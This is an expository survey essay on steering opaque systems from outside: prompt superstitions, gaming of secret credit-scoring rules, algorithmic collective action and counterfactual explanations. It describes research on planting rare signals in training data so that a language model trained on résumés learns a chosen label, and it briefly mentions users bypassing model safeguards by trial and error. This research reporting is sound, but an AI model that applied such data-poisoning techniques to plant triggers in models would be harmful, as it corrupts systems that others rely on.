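People seem to be leaving more for the model to work out. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that explicitly named the action they wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points, and people used fewer polite phrases. They did not measure whether the shorter requests worked. By contrast, DALL-E 3 users wrote longer prompts than DALL-E 2 users, probably because they had to copy a particular picture. A model can't guess details of a picture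 it hasn't seen, such as where a lamp stands, whereas someone who pastes a foreign menu into a chatbot can expect it to guess that they want a translation.

### How a useless phrase gets the credit

Because a chatbot's answers vary at random, a prompt that fails once can succeed when it is tried again. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer to some request half the time, and a hundred people who have just had a bad answer each add "this is very important to me" and try again. Even if the phrase does nothing, about 50 of them will get a good answer.

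Each of those 50 has seen a failure without the phrase and a success with it, and most will stop there. The other 50 try a different phrase, and about 25 succeed. After a third round, about 88 of the original 100 have found a phrase that seems to work. The group's success rate appears to have risen from zero to 50% after the first phrase only because everyone in the group had just failed.

Sharing advice can make this worse. If 1,000 people each try a useless phrase three times on a task that succeeds half the time anyway, about 125 will see it succeed every time, and they are the most likely to recommend it. Advice also spreads faster than evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 included the phrase "Act as a" followed by a role, and that later research on such roles has often produced conflicting results.

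To find out whether a phrase works, a user needs to know how often a retry succeeds without it. After each bad answer, they could toss a coin and resend the original prompt, adding the phrase only if the coin lands heads. Each retry should start a new conversation so that the bad answer isn't part of the input. The user should also decide in advance how many retries to make, and judge the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

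If adding a phrase to the prompt raised the success rate from 50% to 90%, about 20 tries with the phrase and 20 without would usually be enough to show it. A rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 of each. The test should also cover many questions, because someone who compared "please" with "I order you" on a single question might find a real difference of 60 percentage points, then find the opposite on the next.

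Few people would test whether a six-word phrase improves their prompts just to avoid typing it, and they usually don't need to. Someone who can recognise a good answer can keep trying, since five independent tries, each with a 50% chance of success, will all fail only about 3% of the time. A useless phrase does more harm when the user can't judge the answer, because it may make them trust the answer more without improving it.

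### Feeling in control

Psychologists studied false beliefs about control long before chatbots. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, with some choosing their own ticket and others being given one. When asked later what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted more than four times as much on average as those who hadn't. Choosing a ticket didn't improve their chances of winning, so the difference in price can't reflect any real control.

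Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), whose study Adenuga and Dodge mention, found a similar effect with social media news feed settings, even ones that worked at random. The researchers had built the controls, so they knew which ones worked, regardless of how satisfied people said they were. People often blamed themselves when a control didn't do what they expected. A chatbot user who does the same might conclude that the prompt needs better wording when the model can't do the task.

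A little control can also help by making people more willing to use a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and paid them for accuracy. People were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Those who could adjust the forecasts also did better, because they used the algorithm more and it was generally more accurate than they were. The researchers also asked participants how satisfied they were.

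People can also have more control than they feel they have. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) describes experiments in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Beyond a certain amount of help, people felt less responsible for the movement, even though they still decided where the pointer ended up.

Research on how much control users feel they have over generative AI is at an early stage. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a tool that asks clarifying questions and displays its assumptions about a scene before it creates a picture, story or video. Eight colleagues at their own institution used it for half an hour. On average, they rated the change in their sense of agency at 4.09 and in their sense of ownership of the work at 3.22, on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5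 meant an increase. Six of the eight felt more in control than with their usual tools.

These ratings only show how people felt. The study had no comparison group, participants compared the tool with their usual ones from memory, and nobody measured whether the results were closer to what they wanted. One participant, who had picked from a list of options at every step, ended up unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. An experiment like the one with target pictures could show whether the questions also improve effective control.

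### Is skilled use a kind of understanding?

Users have also bypassed models' safeguards without seeing inside the models. If people can achieve this much by trial and error, perhaps a skilled user already understands the model in the way that matters. Someone who can predict how adding an example or removing an instruction will change an answer has learned something true about the system, as Ashby's engineer does about his sealed box.

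*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, the search for wording that works on a particular task, from prompt science, which uses prompts to discover regularities in a model's output. A prompt scientist has to make claims that could turn out to be false, such as that a certain phrase improves accuracy on mathematics problems. By this standard, someone with a collection of favourite phrases doesn't understand much until they have tested when those phrases work.

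The usual objection to steering a model without knowing how it works is that what users learn fails when conditions change. Khan's rules made GPT-5 perform worse, and prompts that people had refined for DALL-E 3 worked no better on DALL-E 2 than other people's prompts. A provider may also change a model without telling its users. Someone who knew why a prompt worked would have a better chance of predicting when it would stop working.

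This is a good argument against relying on memorised phrases, but a weaker one against the skill of testing and revising, since ordinary people adapted to an unfamiliar image model within ten tries. Users can also sometimes understand why a prompt works without knowing the model's internals. Anyone who realised that Khan's rules stopped GPT-4o from misapplying common sense could guess that those rules might hinder a model that applied it correctly.

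However, testing and revising only works when people can see their mistakes. The man will notice at once if an update makes the chatbot wordy again, and he can change his instructions. But if the update makes its medical advice worse, he may go on typing "think like a doctor" and never find out.

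## Can people game a decision rule that is kept secret?

The woman whose bank refused her a loan can't keep revising her application the way the man with the swollen knee revises a prompt. But she can ask friends who applied to the same bank what they wrote and whether they got the money, and she can look for advice online. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that a quick Google search suggested more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

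A loan applicant who finds out what the bank looks for may change her finances to match. Paying her bills on time would make her a better borrower. Opening another credit card, so that she uses a smaller share of her total credit limit, might raise her score without making her more likely to repay. Researchers call the second kind of change *gaming*, and lenders often give it as a reason for keeping their scoring rules secret.

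### When everyone knows the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a game in which the firm moves first:

1. The firm commits to a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features, such as income or number of credit cards.
2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost.
3. The firm applies the rule to the changed features, and does well if its decisions match what people's *original* features deserved.

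Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains them 2. They change their features only if a change that would get them accepted costs less than 2. Formally, a person with features *x* moves to the *x′* that maximises *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*), where *f* is the decision (1 or −1) and *c* is the cost of the change.

The paper's example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number is closely related to success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill the attic with books that nobody will read. The school can allow for this by requiring more books than it would if nobody gamed the rule.

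Suppose a firm gives people scores spread evenly from 0 to 20, and those above 8 are qualified. Raising a score takes effort, so people will do it only if they need less than 2 extra points to be accepted. If the firm set its cutoff at 8, unqualified people between 6 and 8 would raise their scores and get in. The firm therefore sets its cutoff at 10. Everyone above 8 can reach it and nobody else finds it worthwhile, so the firm makes no mistakes. However, people between 8 and 10 have to work to raise their scores even though they were already qualified.

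A good rule is harder to find when there are many features. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where each state has a cost that doesn't depend on how a person got there. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding rules that are only locally best.

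### When people have to guess

A firm might keep a gaming-resistant rule secret for extra protection, but Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues doubted that secrecy would last, because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues analyzed what happens when people learn a secret rule imperfectly. In their model, people see the features of some earlier applicants and the firm's decisions, estimate the rule from these, and change their own features to satisfy the estimate.

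Three definitions describe what can go wrong. Here *f* is the firm's rule and *f̂* is people's estimate of it.

- The *disagreement set* contains everyone whose original features *f* and *f̂* would classify differently.
- The *enlargement set* contains everyone whose actual decision depends on whether they responded to *f* or to *f̂*.
- The *price of opacity* is the firm's error rate when people respond to *f̂*, minus its error rate when they respond to *f*.

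In the example, suppose the firm keeps its cutoff of 10 secret and everybody thinks it is 9.9. People who score between 8 and 9.9 raise their scores only to 9.9, and people between 9.9 and 10 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The firm refuses both groups because their scores are still below 10.

| What people think the cutoff is | Disagreement set | Qualified people refused | Share of all people |
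|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | Nobody | Nobody | 0% |
| 9.9 | 9.9 to 10 (0.5% of people) | 8 to 10 | 10% |
| 10.1 | 10 to 10.1 (0.5% of people) | 8 to 8.1 | 0.5% |

An estimate that is wrong about 0.5% of people therefore leads the firm to misclassify 10%. A better estimate would not help if it were still too low. If people thought the cutoff was 9.99, gaming would bring everyone in the band to that point, just below the real cutoff.

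Overestimating the cutoff is much less harmful. People who think it is 10.1 aim for 10.1 and pass, except those between 8 and 8.1, who think it is out of reach and don't try.

The same asymmetry seems to appear in the paper's simulations. In a simulation with a single feature, the price of opacity was about 35 percentage points roughly half the time and zero otherwise. In another, it levelled off at about 30 points once people had seen around 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the rule were very accurate by then.

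Cautious people could protect themselves by aiming higher than they think they need to. If everybody who believed the cutoff was 9.9 aimed for 10.4, the firm would wrongly refuse only those between 8 and 8.4, or 2% of people. The firm could also take people's beliefs into account if it knew them. But Ghalme and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret also prevents the firm from knowing how people will respond.

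### Learning from friends

Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend money to each other. They trained a rule to reproduce Prosper's risk grades from six features, including available credit, the amount requested and the length of the borrower's credit history. They then simulated how applicants would change these features if they knew the rule, and if they had to estimate it from a sample of decisions.

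Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than anyone could collect from friends. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, the secret rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved.

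Prosper used to have a social network, so the researchers could also simulate applicants who learned only from their friends and friends of friends. One well-connected applicant knew people who had been accepted and others who had been refused, so she correctly concluded that she would be approved and changed nothing. Another would also have been approved without changing anything, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused. She misjudged the rule, changed her features, and was refused as a result. A third had few connections and wrongly thought that getting approved would take too much effort.

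These individual cases are illustrations, and nobody in the data changed anything. The size of the effect depends on the costs the researchers assumed and on treating the website's risk grade as the truth about who is creditworthy. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because people with fewer examples to learn from make worse guesses, and good borrowers can lose loans as a result.

### When secrecy helps the firm

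Secrecy can also reduce errors, which makes the price of opacity negative. Suppose the firm in the example mistakenly sets its cutoff at 9. If the rule is public, everyone above 7 gets in, including the unqualified 5% between 7 and 8. If the rule is secret and people think the cutoff is 10, those between 7 and 8 don't try, while everyone above 8 still gets in. The error rate falls from 5% to zero because people's mistake cancels out the firm's.

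Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity must be positive if the enlargement set, the people whose decisions change because of secrecy, is more than twice as large as the error rate under the public rule. Each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes that the public rule would have made, so if it changes more than twice that many decisions, it must create more mistakes than it corrects. When people think the cutoff of 9 is 8.9, secrecy changes the decisions for everyone between 7 and 9, who make up 10% of people, exactly twice the 5% error rate. Half of the changes are corrections and half are new mistakes, so the price of opacity is zero.

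*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a firm may do best by revealing part of its rule. An employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions, so that qualified candidates can prepare while others would still find it hard to memorise the answers. In the paper's model, applicants start with the same beliefs about which rules the firm might be using, and the firm can truthfully narrow the list. Some information can help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people enough to make gaming worthwhile. But to decide what to reveal, the firm must know what applicants already believe, and the calculation is intractable in general.

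Firms also make decisions year after year, and applicants often know more about past rules than about the current one. Universities, for example, may publish last year's cutoff scores. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a firm that updates its rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of its past rules. Each rule has *γ* times the weight of the one that replaced it, where *γ* is between 0 and 1.

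In the worst case, a firm that hides its rules may make up to about *k* / (1 − *γ*) times as many mistakes as a firm that announces each new rule. Here *k* is the largest number of different starting points from which people could end up with the same features, and *γ* is higher when people remember old rules for longer. If *γ* is 0.9, 1 / (1 − *γ*) is 10. Shao and colleagues also prove that each factor, *k* and 1 / (1 − *γ*), is unavoidable in some situations.

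The factor *k* appears because secrecy makes people's behaviour harder to interpret. When the rule is public, someone who has no chance of acceptance has no reason to change anything, so the firm sees their true features. When it is secret, they may change something in the mistaken hope of being accepted, and the firm can't tell which of the *k* starting points they came from. These are worst-case results for a firm whose learning method uses no randomness and for which a perfect rule exists. They show that secrecy can do a lot of damage, but a typical firm may suffer much less.

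### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya and other developing countries decide whom to lend to based on data about how people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their credit limit. To test this kind of gaming, Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app that collected similar data and paid rewards based on it, and recruited 1,557 people to use it.

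The researchers first measured how hard each kind of behaviour was to change by paying randomly chosen people to, for example, make more calls or receive fewer texts. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Complicated measures were harder to game than simple ones. For example, people could change the average length of their calls more easily than how much the length varied.

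The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them, based on their phone use, as a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Some rules came from standard methods. Others came from a method that accounted for the measured difficulty of changing each behavior and chose the rule that would predict best after people responded to it. The researchers also varied how much people knew about the rule.

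When people knew the rule, the predictive performance of standard rules fell by 23% on average. The performance of rules designed to resist gaming fell by about 8%, and the researchers conclude that the loss from disclosure in this setting is less than 8%. These figures come from the April 2020 version of the paper. The latest version is *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

At first sight, this contradicts the theory. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy usually costs the firm accuracy, while in Kenya disclosure did. But a rule can fail in two ways, as the example with scores from 0 to 20 shows:

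| Cutoff | Mistakes if nobody games | Mistakes if everyone knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ignores gaming) | 0% | 10%, all unqualified people accepted |
| 10 (allows for gaming) | 10%, all qualified people refused | 0% |

The standard rules in Kenya, like the cutoff of 8, worked well only as long as people didn't know about them. Ghalme and colleagues studied firms that had already moved to a cutoff of 10 and so depended on people to respond correctly. In their loan simulation, a robust rule did as badly with poorly informed applicants as it would have if no applicant had changed anything.

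This explains why the robust rules lost less in Kenya, but not why they lost anything at all, since disclosure would have improved them in the idealised example. One likely reason is that some people find it harder than others to change their behaviour, and the researchers could only estimate how hard. The rewards may also have mattered, because the theory assumes a yes-or-no decision, where falling just short of the cutoff loses everything. The Kenyan method was built for decisions about amounts, such as the size of a loan, where a slightly wrong guess usually reduces what people receive only a little. Secrecy is therefore probably more dangerous for a lender that approves or refuses loans than for one that adjusts the interest rate.

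Many companies keep their decision rules secret and update them regularly, which is the usual alternative to designing rules that resist gaming. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the updated rules sometimes performed badly or never stabilized, because people responded to each new version. Updating also depends on the firm noticing the gaming, and a lender may not find out for months that a loan was bad.

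### Pooling what people know

An applicant can learn little about a secret rule from her own refusal, but people can learn more by pooling their data. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a German project that asked the public to donate data so that it could reverse-engineer the secret credit score produced by the company SCHUFA. Comparing thousands of credit reports can show which details tend to go with a high score.

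The cutoff example shows how much pooling could help. Suppose people can see the scores and outcomes of some earlier applicants, drawn at random, and aim for the lowest score that the firm accepted. This score can't be below the real cutoff, so they won't aim too low. With only ten earlier applicants, the lowest accepted score will often be well above 10, and on average the firm will wrongly refuse about 6% of people because those people think they have no chance. With 100 earlier applicants, this falls to about 1%, and with 1,000, to about 0.1%.

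Real credit scores are harder to work out because they combine many details in unknown ways. The people who donate their reports also may not be typical, and someone with an unusual credit history might find nobody like her in the pool. The bank may also add its own rules to the score. Still, a large pool gives ordinary applicants a view of the system closer to an auditor's. It can also help poorly connected people most, if the project publishes its findings.

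### Changing the rule from outside

Many firms train their models on data from their users, so users who coordinate can sometimes change the decision rule itself. One person's data makes almost no difference to a large model, but *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar et al., 2023) shows that a surprisingly small group can be enough.

Their main strategy is to plant a signal. Members of the group add something distinctive to their data, such as a rare symbol in a résumé, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it, such as a particular skill. The model learns the association, and later gives that label to résumés with the symbol. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, states the guarantee as follows:

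*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*) / *α*) × *ξ*

- *α* is the group's share of the people in the training data.
- *ξ* is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- *S*(*α*) is the chance that the trained model gives the desired label to a randomly chosen case after someone adds the signal to it.

The fraction is the number of outsiders who have the signal by accident divided by the number of members. In a training set of one million people, a group with a 0.5% share has 5,000 members. If one in 10,000 outsiders has the signal, there are about 100 such outsiders, or 0.02 per member, and the strategy works at least 98% of the time. If one in 1,000 has it, the guarantee falls to about 80%. If one in 100 has it, there are about twice as many outsiders with the signal as members, and the formula guarantees nothing. The group therefore needs a rare signal more than a large membership.

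The guarantee assumes that the firm's model fits the data as well as possible, but the group needs to know nothing else about how the model works. A better-trained model is easier to influence because it picks up rare patterns more reliably.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether a group of people could control a model's output by altering their résumés in its training data. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to predict people's computing skills, using nearly 30,000 résumés from a website for freelancers. The group marked its résumés by inserting a rare kind of dash after every 20 words. When it could change both the text and the labels, altering fewer than 125 résumés in a training set of 25,000 was enough to control the model's output consistently. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label. Even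 then, the model included the desired skill in its list but did not reliably rank it first.

This difference matters for loans because borrowers can't choose the label, which is the bank's record of whether they repaid. Reliable borrowers could still all put the same unusual mark on their forms, and a model trained on those forms might learn that the mark predicts repayment. But the mark would have no effect if the bank used only fixed fields such as income, and unreliable borrowers could copy it as soon as they heard about it.

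Copying also makes such groups hard to form. If membership costs *c* and outsiders get a share *γ* of the benefit without joining, joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate, *S*(*α*), is greater than *c* / (1 − *γ*). (This *γ* is unrelated to memory.) With a cost of 0.2, the success rate must be above 40% if outsiders get half the benefit. If they get 90%, it would have to be above 200%, which is impossible, so nobody has a selfish reason to join.

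### Sixty playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans working together to get a streaming service to recommend a new song to other people. Each fan added the song to a playlist. The simulation used a recommendation model released by the streaming service Deezer and one million real playlists from Spotify.

The fans' best strategy depended on their group's size. Very small groups did best by placing the song directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so the model had little other evidence about what should follow them. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before a popular one.

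The table shows how often the model recommended the new song, relative to the share of playlists that contained it. A value of 1 means the model recommended the song in proportion to its share of playlists.

| Share of playlists altered | Song in a random position | Song after the least popular one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200 playlists) | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 |

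Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report gains of up to 25 times for groups with as few as 60 playlists. The absolute numbers are small. When 0.02% of playlists produced a gain of 22.8, the model recommended the song for about one playlist in 220. That could still give an unknown musician far more exposure than they would otherwise get.

The fans needed to know which songs were unpopular across the whole service, but they did not need to see inside the model. To estimate this popularity, the researchers collected public play counts from Spotify's website. Although these counts were from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved more than 85% of the gain it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% achieved about half.

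The strategy had little effect on other listeners. In fewer than 15% of cases, the new song displaced one the listener would have wanted, even when the group had more than 3% of the playlists, and no particular artist lost out. But nobody has tested the strategy on a live service, which might detect the pattern and ignore it. Famous artists could also use the strategy, and they have more fans to recruit.

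Later papers study less convenient conditions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) improves the guarantees and finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) provides a theory for several groups trying to influence the same model, where success depends on their sizes and on how far their goals agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues this work. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers models trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no individual's data has much influence. This noise should also weaken small groups, so protecting users' privacy may reduce their power over the model.

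### Who gains when only some people know

People rarely all learn a secret rule at the same time. Suppose that in the cutoff example some people know the rule and raise their scores when they benefit from doing so, while the rest don't change theirs. The table shows the firm's mistakes with each cutoff.

| Share of people who know the rule | Cutoff of 8: unqualified people accepted | Cutoff of 10: qualified people refused |
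|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

If the firm minds both kinds of mistake equally, it should keep the cutoff at 8 until half the people know the rule, then raise it to 10. A cutoff between the two is never better than both. At first, unqualified insiders gain and the firm loses. Once the firm raises the cutoff, those insiders lose their advantage, and the rule instead harms qualified people who don't know that they are now expected to raise their scores. They did nothing wrong, and they can't tell from a refusal alone that other people's gaming caused it.

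At that stage, publishing the rule would help both the firm and the people it wrongly refuses. But publication helps only those who hear about it and are able to respond. Even if everyone knew the rule, some people might be unable to raise their scores enough. If half could raise theirs by only 1 point instead of 2, the firm would still refuse the people in that half with scores between 8 and 9, who make up 2.5% of everyone. Disclosure to a few well-placed people can be worse than secrecy or full publication. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could receive benefits. The resulting manipulation cost the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

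The woman can't find out how many other applicants know her bank's rule. If she has to guess, the asymmetry suggests that she should compare herself with people the bank accepted and aim somewhat above the weakest of them, rather than try to meet the cutoff exactly. She should also start, where she can, with changes worth making anyway. Paying off a debt would benefit her even if the bank still refused her, but opening an extra credit card because she misunderstood the rule would not.

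## What can people be told about a decision without opening the system?

The bank that refused the woman a loan could tell her what would have changed its decision, so that she would not have to guess at the rule. It could do this without publishing its model, and she would not need to know any statistics to use the answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies give people such an answer after every automated decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

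A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the decision to differ. Ideally, it describes the smallest change that would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before they try again. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

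### The nearest application that would have passed

Suppose the woman's bank approves a loan when

2 × income (in thousands) + 5 × years in current job ≥ 100

She earns 35,000 and has been in her job for four years, so she scores 70 + 20 = 90. The bank could truthfully tell her either that an income of 40,000 would have brought her to 100 or that six years in the job would have.

With a more complicated model, the bank needs software to find such changes. The software keeps the model fixed and looks for an altered application *x′* that minimises

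*λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*x* is the real application, *x′* is the altered one, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered application, and *y′* is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when the output is far from the target, and *d* measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The software raises *λ*, the weight on hitting the target, until the output is close enough. The method works even on a neural network that nobody can explain.

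The distance *d* has to compare money with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature *k* by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over all features of |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x′*<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

If the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for years in the job, a rise of 5 in income counts as 0.5 and two more years count as 1, so the software picks income. If the bank's other customers varied more in how long they had held their jobs, with a MAD of 5, the two extra years would count as only 0.4, and the software would pick them instead, even though the woman's situation and the bank's rule were the same.

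A badly chosen distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they didn't scale the features, the search produced impossible earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. When they divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, the search changed the exam scores but not the grade averages. For both of the black students in their examples, it also changed the student's race to white. This is evidence that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that keeps race the same doesn't show that race made no difference, because it reveals only some of the facts a decision depended on.

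### From a number to an action

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the features in a model often don't correspond to anything a person can do. To earn more, the woman might ask for a raise or look for another job, and these have different effects on her score.

| What she does | Income (thousands) | Years in current job | Score |
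|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 4 | 90 |
| Gets a raise of 5,000 now | 40 | 4 | 100 |
| Waits two years | 35 | 6 | 100 |
| Waits one year and gets a raise of 2,500 | 37.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Takes a new job that pays 42,000 | 42 | 0 | 84 |

If the bank mentioned only income, the new job would look like the obvious answer, but it would lower her score. She would need more than three years in the new job to qualify, whereas she would have qualified after two years in her old job without a raise. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender can mislead people by leaving out what they must *not* change.

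The bank also doesn't know what else matters to her. Staying in her job might be the quickest way to get a loan but still be a bad idea if another employer offers better health insurance. To advise her well, the bank would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices.

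The bank may also change its model during those two years. If it raised its cutoff to 110, she would reach 100 as advised and be refused again. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must honour even if it has changed its model. That would protect her, but it would also oblige the bank to keep lending by a rule it might have good reason to drop, for example after a recession.

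Choosing what to mention gives the lender some power. Most lenders set an interest rate as well as saying yes or no, so a lender could tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan but not how to qualify for a cheap one. Giving her several options would help, but it may reveal more than the lender wants. If she knows that the bank adds up points for income and years, the two options in the example reveal the whole rule, which counts a year in the job as much as 2,500 of income. A real model has many more features and would take many more answers to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about copying or gaming to limit how much people can explore.

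### Advice that allows for how the world works

Computer scientists have tried to meet some of these objections by studying *recourse*. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things they can actually alter. The paper's software searches a list of feasible actions for the easiest one that would turn a refusal into an approval. The list excludes changes such as becoming younger or giving up a doctorate. The software can also produce a list of alternatives, such as cutting the number of credit cards from five to three, or reducing debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

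The software can also prove that no feasible action would work. This is useful to a regulator, because a model can leave some people with no way to get approved even if its formula is simple and public. But the method covers only linear models, which add up weighted features, like the one the woman's bank uses. Someone also has to decide which actions are feasible and how much of a burden each one would be, which differs from person to person.

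Ustun and colleagues treat the change in each feature as the action itself. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, account for how changing one feature can change another. In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000, so an ordinary counterfactual would ask for a $25,000 raise. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant qualifies because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

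To calculate this, the lender must know exactly how each feature affects the others, and there must be no hidden factor that affects more than one of them. Lenders rarely know this much. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though a lender that knows only which features affect which can still find advice that will probably work.

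Neither approach deals with a lender that changes its model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists among the field's usual assumptions that the model stays fixed and that the world changes only through the applicant's own efforts. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites evidence that a counterfactual found for one model may fail on another that is equally accurate, so a new model could reject the woman despite her work, even if it is no stricter overall.

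Wachter and colleagues left causes out on purpose, because causal models are hard to build and explain, and because they thought an important use of counterfactuals was to help people find errors in their data. This defence works well for errors. Suppose the bank tells the woman that it would have approved the loan if she hadn't missed a payment last year, but she never missed one. Correcting the record changes only that entry, so it doesn't matter how her income affects her savings. The defence doesn't cover people whose data are correct and who want to know what to do next.

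### Whether the advice works in practice

People also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank turns her down and tells her that she needs $14,000. She plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year, save it, and reapply at 34. She assumes that a higher income can't hurt her chances and that being two years older won't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false, and she couldn't tell from the bank's letter.

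Günther and colleagues suggest that lenders add to their advice the conditions under which it holds. On a sample card made from German credit data, the applicant learns that savings of 100 marks would be enough and that more would do no harm. The applicant also learns that the advice holds only if they don't open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision.

Most user studies have measured what people think of such explanations, not whether they later get the loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises several. People generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after a refusal, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs may be worse than a list. In one study, people who found the advice reasonable were much more likely to accept the decision, which might suit lenders but doesn't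 show that the advice was good.

Participants in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) judged proposed changes by whether they could make them. One said they couldn't raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs, and changing jobs is the step that would set the woman back.

The evidence is mixed on whether counterfactuals help people understand a decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions made with AI help, people who saw counterfactuals tended to understand the information on the screen less well. Six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and six called them unclear. The form of the explanation may matter. Günther and colleagues cite *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) as showing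 that people find a range of acceptable values easier to understand than a single figure. VanNostrand and colleagues also found that people wanted the explanation itself justified, and a counterfactual alone doesn't provide that justification.

A true reason can be useless as advice when several rules each justify a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model given the rules and the application mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

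Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, covering benefits and access to computer systems, and calculated whether changing the facts each explanation mentioned could reverse the decision. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, no change to those facts would have reversed the refusal. But when a refusal had several causes, 92% to 99% of the explanations from the leading commercial models mentioned facts that could reverse it. For most of the models that reasoned before answering, that share fell below 80% when four or more independent reasons applied.

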